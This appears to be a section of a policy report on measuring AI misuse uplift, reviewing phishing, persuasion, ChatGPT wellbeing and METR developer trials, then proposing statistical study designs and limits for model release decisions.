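Phishing is the closest thing to a test case for AI misuse because it is a common crime that researchers can safely imitate. They usually measure the click rate, the share of recipients who click a link in the email.

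Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers in four groups of about 25 (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). An ordinary phishing email had a click rate of 12%. Emails that an AI had tailored to each recipient had a rate of 54%, as did an email by human experts. An earlier trial with 112 people, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), found click rates of 30% to 44% for AI-written emails and 19% to 28% for ordinary ones.

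The workplace experiments are far larger. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested emails on 9,129 employees of a US university. AI-written emails got clicks from 12.2% of recipients, compared with 10.9% for human-written ones. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested about 7,700 staff at a German university, where AI-personalised emails got clicks from 10.0% of recipients.

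| Study | Recipients | AI-written | Written by people | Ordinary or generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 volunteers | 30–44% | 69–79% | 19–28% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 volunteers | 54% (personalised) | 54% | 12% |
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 employees | 12.2% | 10.9% | – |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 employees | 10.0% (personalised) | 24.2% (personalised) | 3.7–4.1% |

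With about 25 people in the group, the 95% confidence interval for the 54% runs from roughly a third to almost three-quarters, so chance can't explain the gap between 54% and 10%. A more likely reason is that the recipients differed. Heiding and colleagues recruited people around universities with a $5 reward, asked for their affiliation and field, and said that the project would use these details to send targeted marketing emails. People who have signed up for such emails have a good reason to open them. The German staff were briefed about phishing a week before the emails began and told to delete anything suspicious.

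The small trial therefore probably overstates how often people click in ordinary life, and the German experiment may understate it. The German team also used small models that ran on its own computers, and it describes its result as a conservative lower bound. Click rates have been higher at other workplaces. Czybik and colleagues report that *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) found rates above 30% for AI-written emails, particularly in smaller companies.

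Both studies of personalised emails found that they work better than generic ones, but the advantage was 42 percentage points among the volunteers and only about six in the German experiment. Even that six-point gap is partly due to differences between the people who got each kind of email. Czybik and colleagues could personalise emails only for staff with information about them online, and most of the people who got generic emails had none. About 600 people with such information got a generic email, and about 6% of them clicked, by a rough average of their subgroups. The click rate for AI-personalised emails was less than double that figure, whereas in the headline comparison it was almost triple the rate for generic emails.

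The finding that AI matches human experts held up less well. It was roughly true in the US experiment, where the AI's rate was 1.2 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 2.5. In Germany, emails personalised by a security researcher had a rate of 24.2%, well over twice the AI's. That figure comes from only 99 people, but the lower end of its confidence interval is still about 16%. In the small trial, the human experts had written one email for their whole group, so the AI was compared with a less personal message.

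Later reports nevertheless presented the trial's 54% click rate as a fact about real attacks. In its annual report on digital security, Microsoft (2025) stated that 54% of recipients click on automated phishing with AI, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Only an endnote connects this to the trial, and the passage doesn't mention the 101 volunteers. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* then reported that AI "is now actually 4.5x more successful" at getting people to click.

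Click rates also leave out the time and money that go into each email, which may be where AI contributes most to phishing. The security researcher in Germany spent seven minutes on each email, or about 29 minutes of work per click. The AI emails cost about $150 in total and produced 330 clicks, or about 45 cents per click. An attacker with AI can therefore do much better overall even if each email is less effective. A trial that gives each participant one task and records only whether they succeed would miss this kind of uplift.

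### Political persuasion

Persuasion trials have the opposite problem from small phishing studies. They can be very large and precise but omit the step that limits persuasion in real life, which is getting people to listen.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) report two online survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in total. In the first, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that US states charge their residents. Others watched either a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the policy or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points compared with the unrelated video. On an index of three related questions, more than half of the effect remained five weeks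 later.

The second experiment used a newer model, three political issues and ordinary campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot again did no better than the human alternative, and on one of two measures it did slightly worse. The uplift from AI was therefore close to zero per person reached for a campaign that could already show people a good advert. A study that compared the chatbot only with the unrelated video would have reported an uplift of 13 points.

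The participants had to watch or chat because the survey asked them to. To estimate what would happen otherwise, Chen and colleagues looked at how many people start a conversation after seeing an advert for one. Of 8,253 people who saw it, 73 did, or 0.9%. The effect on everybody the campaign reaches depends on this share:

**effect per person reached = share who take part × average effect on those who take part**

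If the 0.9% who chat respond like the survey's participants, the average effect across everyone the advert reaches is 0.9% × 13, or about 0.12 percentage points. An advert that reached 100,000 people would change about 115 minds, while applying the survey result to all of them would give 13,000. People who accept an invitation to discuss politics may also be easier or harder to persuade than average.

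Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs less with a chatbot ($48 to $74) than with traditional methods ($100), after counting the cost of getting people's attention. But campaigns can currently buy far more traditional persuasion. They conclude that chatbots are probably not a substantial threat to democracies yet, and that the risk will grow as more people use them. Wider use matters for misuse because somebody who controlled a popular chatbot would not need adverts to find an audience.

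### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used both a trial and platform records to study loneliness, dependence and other aspects of wellbeing. It has no direct bearing on misuse, but it is one of the best examples of the two methods side by side.

The trial gave 981 people different versions of ChatGPT and different instructions for using it over 28 days. The platform study used automated classifiers to detect emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. Both studies linked very heavy use to signs of emotional dependence and found that most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral ways, while a small group accounted for much of the emotional content.

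The agreement between the trial and the field data is only weak evidence of causation, weaker than such agreement usually is, because participants decided how much to use ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned the version and the instructions. Heavy use may make people dependent, or dependent people may use it more, and the trial can't distinguish between these explanations any better than the logs can.

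Logs and trials can leave different impressions of how voice compares with text. In a preliminary analysis of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers found emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. In the trial, using voice went with better wellbeing once the researchers adjusted for how long people spent with ChatGPT. Both results can be true, since more emotional cues don't necessarily mean voice is worse for people, and an emotional conversation can be good for somebody. The trial's result depends on the adjustment, though, and the type of model may itself have affected how long people spent with ChatGPT.

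The platform study was better at finding extreme users. It followed people who, on at least one day, were among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice feature. A random sample of 981 people from a service with more than 400 million weekly users would probably include none of them. The researchers could use the logs to find such people and see how they behave, and use the trial to test how changing the product affects more typical users. Phang and colleagues call the two approaches highly complementary, and their own results support this.

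### Software developers

METR ran a small trial of AI help for programmers and then tried to repeat it, which is rare. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks from their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. The study was much more realistic than most because the tasks were real work. AI made the developers 19% slower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower.

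METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten returning developers (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the results very weak evidence about the size of any change.

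The main reason is that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI helps with from the study, the measured saving will be only 14%. METR therefore thinks its new estimates are probably too low, and that AI speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025.

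METR's first trial may have been right at the time. Better tools came out within months, so anyone still relying on the 19% slowdown a year later would have been using evidence about different products. A developer who relies on a reassuring misuse trial of an earlier model takes a similar risk. Misuse trials could also have trouble recruiting if the people who get the most from AI refuse to join a study that might require them to work without it.

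Field data can't simply replace the trial. METR reported in February 2026 that Claude Code had written about 4% of the public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. That share is good evidence that people use the tool, but it doesn't show how long the same work would have taken without it. In a later article about its survey of AI users, METR (2026) describes evidence from broad deployment as very large in scale and relatively cheap, but distorted by who uses the tools and often hard to interpret.

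### What changes at scale

Results that are accurate for a trial's participants can still be wrong for a population, because a widely available tool changes who acts and how others respond.

One reason is that people choose whether to use AI, and METR's missing tasks suggest that they often know where it helps them most. Suppose an AI tool raises the success rate of one fraudster in five by 20 percentage points and does nothing for the rest. A trial that gave it to everyone would find an average gain of 4 points. If only the fifth who benefit then adopt it, the average gain across all fraudsters is still 4 points. But an analyst who multiplied the trial's 4 points by the 20% who use the tool would predict 0.8 points, a fifth of the true figure.

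Attackers can also learn from their results, while a trial usually fixes the method in advance. Bethany and colleagues tested three phishing scenarios, and the choice of scenario mattered far more than whether an AI or a person wrote the email. The most effective scenario got 21.5% of recipients to click, and the least effective got 4.7%. The study's average was 11.5%, but a criminal who noticed the difference would soon send only the best one. So far, many attackers seem to have made smaller changes. Columbia Engineering reports that Hao, Cidon and colleagues found that AI now writes more than half of spam, and that attackers mainly use it to fix typos and grammar, with little change in strategy.

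Defenders respond as well. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months, before attackers had today's AI. According to Bethany and colleagues' summary, warnings attached to emails made employees less likely to fall for them, and reports from employees could help detect new attacks. The German experiment left out spam filtering, an important defence, because the university set its filter to let the test emails through.

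AI may strengthen those defences. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of 363 phishing emails without wrongly flagging any legitimate ones. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate of false alarms could have been as high as about 15%, which would make a filter useless in an ordinary inbox.

Finally, one person's use of AI can affect another person's result, although a standard trial assumes it doesn't. Suppose a phishing email would get clicks from 10% of 10,000 employees, or 1,000 people, if each of them saw it alone. If early recipients report it and the security team deletes it after 2,000 people have seen it, it will get only about 200 clicks. Such effects can also increase clicks, for example if so many AI-written emails arrive that the team is too busy to investigate each report. In politics, rival campaigns with equally good chatbots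 might largely cancel each other out.

Even the nudge research provides little evidence on this. DellaVigna and Linos note that scaling up in their setting did not test such wider effects. A reminder to one person rarely changes how well a reminder to another works. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) considers substitution, where one action replaces another, as a further reason effects may shrink. Substitution also matters for crime, because if AI leads criminals to switch from one fraud to another, a count of the new fraud will overstate the total increase in harm.

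### How little of this concerns serious misuse

Of the four AI comparisons, only phishing concerns a crime. Researchers sent all the emails in the phishing experiments and measured how well they worked on recipients. None of the experiments compared criminals with and without AI, so even these studies do not directly measure the uplift relevant to a release decision. Most also did not track what recipients did after clicking. Bethany and colleagues did, and found that about 5% of recipients entered data on the linked page, less than half of those who clicked. This still does not measure money lost to fraud.

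Averaging these cases would not give a justifiable discount to apply to a small study, such as a trial of AI and biological weapons. The government nudges had about 16% of the average effect in the journals, and the German click rate was about 19% of the rate among volunteers. The persuasion estimate fell to about 1% once it allowed for people's willingness to chat. These figures describe an effect, a success rate and a rate of participation, and they have no common cause. In the METR case, the estimate changed direction.

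There is no field result for catastrophic weapons to compare with a trial. The nearest comparison is between tests on a computer and work in a laboratory, and AI helped novices much less in the laboratory. Both were studies with volunteers, and neither shows what a determined attacker could do outside a study.

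## Study designs that can support a release decision

A developer can't wait for a field test of AI and catastrophic weapons, so it has to rely on trials, logs and contests. This evidence can guide a release decision only if the developer has said beforehand which result would change its safeguards, because otherwise it can interpret almost any result as support for the release it already wanted.

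### Setting the limit first

The plan should first set the largest gain in success rate that would be acceptable under the current safeguards. The developer keeps those safeguards if the study shows that the gain is below this limit and tightens them if it is above. The plan also needs a default for inconclusive results, which for severe harm should be to tighten the safeguards.

The right limit depends on how bad each success would be. Rearranging the expected-harm identity gives:

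**limit on the gain = largest acceptable yearly loss / (people who get past the safeguards × loss per success)**

In this invented example, 20 people a year get past the safeguards and the largest acceptable expected loss is $100 million a year. The last column gives the number of participants a trial would need to show that the gain is below the limit, if 5% succeed both with and without AI.

| Loss per success | Limit on the gain | People needed in each group |
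|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5 percentage points | 235 |
| $250 million | 2 percentage points | 1,470 |
| $1 billion | 0.5 percentage points | 23,500 |

If the harm is ten times worse, the limit must be ten times lower and the trial a hundred times larger. The trial would then need 47,000 people, and no laboratory could run one that large. But if better safeguards cut the number of people who get through from 20 to two, the limit for a $1 billion harm rises to 5 points, and 235 people per group are enough again.

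The acceptable loss is a judgement about other people's safety, and a developer profits from setting it high. A government body should therefore set it, using the developer's estimates for the other terms. Where no government does, the developer can at least file its limit with an outsider before testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, recommends this. In its sample text, an imaginary developer tells the British and US government AI institutes in advance that its model will move into a higher risk tier if it meets at least three of five conditions, one of which is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices.

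Those numbers are only illustrations, but they show why a developer should base its limit on the harm. If 5% of novices succeed without AI, a rise to 34% with AI would not meet the uplift condition. A rise to 35% would meet it, but would change nothing unless the model also met the other two conditions.

A government could also use forecasts to choose a limit. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast of the yearly risk of a catastrophic outbreak was 0.4 percentage points higher in a scenario where AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. If risk rises linearly with the success rate, a 5-point gain in success would add about 0.1 points of yearly risk. A government that would accept no more added risk than that could set the limit at 5 points, but it would be relying on guesses that nobody can check.

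### Showing that an effect is below the limit

An ordinary trial tests the assumption that AI makes no difference. In a test against a limit, the developer instead has to disprove the assumption that the gain from AI is at least as large as the limit. Medical researchers call this design a non-inferiority test and use it to show, for example, that a more convenient drug is not much worse than the usual one.

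The researchers calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound, which will be above the true gain in 95% of repeated studies. The model passes if this bound is below the limit. A very small trial has a wide margin of error, so the model will usually fail. A developer that wants a reassuring result therefore has a reason to recruit more people, whereas in an ordinary trial, which tests for a statistically significant gain, it has a reason to recruit fewer.

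If AI truly makes no difference, the trial needs roughly this many people for 80% power:

**people per group = 6.18 × 2 × p × (1 − p) / limit²**

Here p is the success rate in both groups, and the 6.18 follows from the power and the one-sided 5% test. With a 5% success rate, excluding a 5-percentage-point rise requires 6.18 × 0.095 / 0.0025, or about 235 people per group. Excluding a 2-point rise requires about 1,470 per group.

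These are minimum figures, because a capable model probably makes some difference. If AI raises success from 5% to 7%, the trial must distinguish a true gain of 2 points from a limit of 5 points, which takes about 770 people per group.

The Active Site trial had about 76 people per group, but its upper bound was only about 5 points, partly because the AI group happened to do slightly worse than the control group. One standard approximation gives 4.9 points and another gives 5.4, so whether the model met a 5-point limit would have depended on the choice of method. The plan therefore has to specify the statistical method as well as the limit.

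*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* mentions equivalence testing, which is closely related to testing uplift against a limit, in a single line about small or null effects. That is too little guidance for the studies that matter most to safety. The paper also recommends a significance threshold of 0.005. A stricter threshold makes it easier to report no significant uplift in an ordinary trial, but harder to clear a model in a test against a limit. Excluding a 5-point rise with a one-sided 0.5% test takes about 445 people per group. For weapons, wrongly clearing a model is the worse mistake, so the strict threshold should be used in the test against a limit.

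### Forecasts, intermediate steps and pilots

Before a trial ends, researchers can ask forecasters to predict its result and say how much risk they would infer from each possible outcome. If the researchers file these answers before the result is known, nobody can later claim to have expected it all along. This costs little compared with the trial and helps a developer turn a success rate into a judgement about risk.

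The question put to forecasters has to describe a specific result. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues also gave a baseline of 0.3%, but their estimate rose only to 0.7% for a fivefold uplift in the laboratory. The panels and questions differed, so the gap is weak evidence about either ability. However, a developer that asked only whether AI was "good at biology" would not know which of these estimates to use.

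Scoring intermediate steps gets more information from each participant. Suppose AI doubles the odds of success. If 5% of people finish the whole task without AI, a trial needs about 510 people per group to detect the effect. If 50% reach a halfway stage without AI, the trial needs only about 130 people per group to detect a doubling of the odds at that stage. The extra work is mostly staff recording participants' progress.

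The steps need careful placement. Hong and colleagues registered a milestone for each task in advance, but the milestones came too late to separate people who had made good early progress from people who had made almost none. The 22-step analysis, done afterwards, fixed this. Participants could also choose which task to work on, and some tasks opened only after success at another, so a comparison on one task can mix AI's effect with differences in who attempted it. Early steps are best for deciding whether a model deserves a larger trial. They are weaker evidence for clearing it for release, because faster early progress doesn't always lead to success, and people can succeed later without it.

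Researchers need a good estimate of the baseline rate before they can choose a trial's sample size. If five of 100 people in a pilot succeed without AI, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. Excluding a 5-point rise would then take roughly 105 to 490 people per group, depending on the true baseline rate. That range is still wide, but a pilot with ten people would be almost useless for estimating the baseline. A pilot that only measures the baseline doesn't need an AI group, which halves its size.

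Pilots are slow, since a pilot of an eight-week task takes eight weeks. Researchers can save some time by checking the success rate, combined across groups, partway through the main trial and recruiting more people if their original estimate of it was wrong. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues also suggested using AI agents as trial participants in pilots. Agents could quickly expose a badly designed computer task, but they can't show how often human novices succeed.

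### Repeated trials and fixed models

Righetti of METR proposes perhaps two large trials a year, and more over time, alongside the quick benchmarks that developers run for every model. Each trial would check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. AI companies could pool the money, or government institutes could run the trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so two like it each year would cost $3.8 million. But a trial that could rule out a 5-point rise would need about three times as many participants.

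One trial can't establish how benchmark scores relate to uplift, because it provides only one data point. Several trials with the same tasks would show whether higher scores go with larger gains. This requires a repeatable method, and Active Site presents its method as repeatable.

If the evidence has to be continuous, Righetti suggests a trial that keeps recruiting people as new models come out. Such a trial needs fewer participants if it compares several models with one control group. With 235 people per group, four separate trials would need 1,880 people, while four AI groups and one shared control group would need 1,175. Making the control group twice as large as each AI group reduces the total to about 1,060 for the same precision.

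When four models share a control group, an unusually weak group makes them all look more dangerous than they are, and an unusually strong one makes them all look safer. Controls also go out of date as people and search engines change, so researchers should compare each AI group mainly with controls recruited at the same time.

Repeated testing also raises the chance of wrongly clearing a model. If a model's true gain is exactly at the limit, a one-sided 5% test will wrongly clear it 5% of the time. Over ten independent tests of such models, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 40%. A regulator that wants to limit this risk across the whole series should therefore require a stricter threshold for each test.

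A decision about one model also requires a fixed version of it. Paskov and colleagues describe arrangements in which the company guarantees access to a snapshot for the whole study and gives every configuration an identifier. The snapshot has to include the hidden instructions, filters and tools around the model. Outside researchers can use it through a secure service, so the company doesn't have to publish the model. But the company has to keep an old version running, and by the end of the study, the results may apply to a product few people still use. In a continuous trial, researchers can add the new version as another group.

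### Several sites

The Active Site trial took place in one laboratory. Repeating it at other sites would test whether its result depended on local participants, staff or equipment. Each site should have its own AI and control groups, because if only one site had AI, the effect of AI could not be separated from other differences between the sites.

A larger trial at one site can't replace a trial at several sites. Suppose the true gain from AI varies between sites with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Even with unlimited participants, an estimate of the average gain based on one site would typically be off by 3 points. Using four sites chosen at random would reduce the typical error to 1.5 points, and using nine would reduce it to 1 point.

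The main costs of a multi-site study are equipment and trained staff at each site. Sites are also rarely a random sample. Nine laboratories in rich university towns might get very similar results, all from participants who are unlike the people of concern.

Having independent teams repeat a study also provides a check on the original researchers. *Principles and Guidelines* cites recent evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when tested with new data. Registering a trial in advance removes some causes of these failures, but it doesn't correct for a faulty measure or an unusual group of participants. A regulator should want results from more than one team before it relaxes safeguards across a whole industry.

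### Staged releases

Companies often release a model to some users before others. One of the uplift researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that this is a cheap opportunity for research, because companies will often "deploy in phases" anyway. If server capacity or a lottery decides who gets access first, the later users can act as a control group:

**effect of the release = change among early users − change among later users**

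Suppose detected misuse rises from 40 to 60 accounts per million among early users, and from 40 to 50 among people still waiting for access. The release appears to have added ten accounts per million, and some wider change the other ten. A company could use this result to decide whether to continue the release or tighten its filters first.

The comparison fails if the company chooses early users because it trusts them. Low misuse among organisations that had to apply for access, for example, would be little evidence about misuse by the public. Attackers in the waiting group may also borrow or buy an account with early access, which would make the effect look smaller.

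Assigning access to individual users by lottery gives the strongest evidence. To detect a rise from 10 to 15 misusers per million accounts, a company would need about 7.9 million accounts in each group, which is impossible in a laboratory but feasible for a popular service. If the company instead assigns access by country, millions of users provide much less information, because everyone in a country shares news, laws and criminals.

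This design suits common harms that the company can detect and reverse, such as spam and attempted fraud. It is unsuitable for weapons because an attack would be too rare to measure and too damaging to permit in an experiment. It also can't replace an uplift trial, because company records rarely show whether people succeeded.

### Combining the sources

Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with complementary designs, and adding forecasts or scenarios when the question changes faster than researchers can answer it. A developer can combine these sources using the expected-harm identity, by estimating a range for each factor from the best source available and widening it to account for known bias.

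In this invented example, a model with 40 million users could help people commit a type of fraud that costs $5 million each time it succeeds. The developer is considering a filter that would prevent half of the extra fraud resulting from the model but would cost $4 million a year, mostly by blocking legitimate work.

| Factor | Source | Range from the source | Low, central and high values after widening |
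|---|---|---|---|
| People who try each year | Logs, with two-phase sampling | 100 to 400 | 40, 200, 1,000 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | Red-team competition | 12% to 18% | 7.5%, 15%, 30% |
| Gain in success rate | Controlled trial | 1 to 5 points | 1, 3, 9 points |

The developer widens the first range because one person may use several accounts and the classifier may miss disguised requests. It widens the second in both directions because contestants may be more skilled than ordinary fraudsters or less determined. It raises only the upper end of the third because it assumes that the trial's volunteers used AI less well than committed criminals would.

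Developers have to judge how far to widen a range, but past comparisons can guide them. Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks done on a computer (or about three and a half times, if that figure is an odds ratio), while the pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task was 1.42 times. A developer with only a computer study should therefore allow for a laboratory ratio two and a half to three times smaller than the one it measured.

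Multiplying the central values gives 200 × 0.15 × 0.03 = 0.9 extra frauds a year, or $4.5 million in losses. The filter would prevent half of that, $2.25 million, so it wouldn't be worth $4 million. But the low values give 0.03 frauds and the high values give 27, so the central estimate could be about 26 frauds too low but less than one too high.

The developer therefore needs an average over the possibilities. Suppose it gives each central value a 50% chance and each low and high value a 25% chance. The averages are then 360 people, 16.9% and 4 percentage points. If the factors are independent, the expected number of extra frauds is 2.43, which would cost about $12.2 million. The filter would prevent about $6.1 million of that loss and is worth buying. If the people most likely to get past the safeguards also gain most from AI, the expected number is higher.

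Incident records can test the top of the range. If a capture-recapture estimate suggested that a fifth of such frauds become public, 27 extra frauds a year would lead to about five public cases. If a year passed with none, it would look very unlikely that the high values were all correct.

The developer can now work out which factor would be most valuable to learn. If it learned that only 40 people try, the filter would prevent just $0.675 million of harm a year, and dropping it would save $3.325 million a year. With 200 people, dropping it would save $0.625 million, and with 1,000, the developer should keep it. Weighted by probability, the savings from learning how many people try average $1.14 million a year.

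| Factor the developer learns exactly | Average yearly saving from a better decision |
|---|---|
| People who try | $1.14 million |
| Gain in success rate | $0.62 million |
| Share who get past the safeguards | $0.33 million |

The next study should therefore be a better check of the logs, unless it costs far more than expected. A $1.9 million trial would take about three years to pay for itself, even if it measured the gain perfectly. Real studies only reduce uncertainty, so these savings are upper limits.

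If the loss from each success is large or small enough, none of the three studies can change this decision. If each success cost $1 billion, even the lowest values would imply an expected loss of $30 million a year, so the $4 million filter would be worth buying in every case. It would never be worth buying if each success cost $10,000, because even the highest values would imply an expected loss of only $270,000 a year. More evidence helps when some plausible results would favour the filter and others would not.

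### Two reporting standards

Outsiders can check this reasoning only if developers publish enough of it. Two recent sets of standards cover different parts of the job.

| | STREAM (2025) | *Principles and Guidelines* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Benchmarks for chemical and biological abilities | Randomised trials of how AI affects people |
| Number of items | 28 | 33 |
| What it covers | How fully a developer reports its tests | How researchers design, analyse and report a trial |
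| Link to decisions | What evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion | The smallest effect that would matter in practice, set before the analysis |
| Sensitive details | An outside body can vouch for them | Public sharing of data with identities removed |

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a reporting standard, in consultation with 23 experts. A developer earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each item. The developer has to say which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them. But a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it completely, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

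STREAM's main list doesn't fully cover human uplift studies, though an appendix gives preliminary advice on them. The appendix recommends reporting how researchers recruited participants, how much AI training participants received, which safeguards were active and what the study lacked the power to show. These details would have made several of the developers' trials much easier to interpret.

*Principles and Guidelines* gives more detailed advice on running the trial. It recommends that researchers choose one main outcome, define in advance when they will stop collecting data, and disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing. Its template for reporting a result includes the population, the task, the comparison group, the period, and the size of the effect with its uncertainty. A developer that filled in this template would find it hard to claim that its model is safe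 in general based on a null result from an eight-week study of novices.

The guidelines are demanding, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies. Their preference for public data is also hard to apply to weapons research, where publishing a participant's conversation with the AI might be dangerous. STREAM handles this better by letting an independent body see the details and publish a statement about them. A developer could sensibly use the trial guidelines to design its study and STREAM's section on interpreting results to explain its decision. It would still need another source for the acceptable level of harm, because neither document sets one.

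### Trials and release schedules

A developer with two weeks before a release can't run an eight-week trial, and a shorter one may omit the skills that matter. The best solution is to release the model with strong safeguards and relax them only if a later trial shows that the gain is below the limit. Delay then hurts legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the filters block, and gives the developer a commercial reason to pay for the trial.

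Releasing first with weak safeguards is harder to defend. Righetti argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away. In the fraud example, the new filter could have prevented about $3 million in expected fraud over a six-month wait. If each success cost $1 billion, that figure would be about $600 million.

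This approach doesn't work for open-weight releases, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The evidence has to come before the release, and the limit has to be much lower. In the earlier example, the harm costs $100 million per success, 20 of the 100 people who try get past the safeguards, and the limit is 5 points. If the acceptable loss of $100 million has to cover five years of use, the limit falls to 1 point and the trial needs about 5,900 people per group. If all 100 people can also remove the safeguards, the limit falls to 0.2 points and the trial needs about 147,000 people per group.

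A trial of realistic size could therefore give a developer good reason to withhold the weights, but it could rarely justify releasing them when the possible harm is this severe. Offering the model through the developer's servers first would allow time for a trial and show how people try to misuse it, but the limit would still need to be as low.

A decision to release a weaker model is easier to support. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample report, scoring below novices on a simple multiple-choice test of the relevant knowledge counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. The developer still has to allow for improvements that other people make after downloading the model, and STREAM requires a statement about performance over the next 12 to 24 months for open releases. Such a test cannot provide this evidence for the strongest models, which already beat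 experts on many biology benchmarks.
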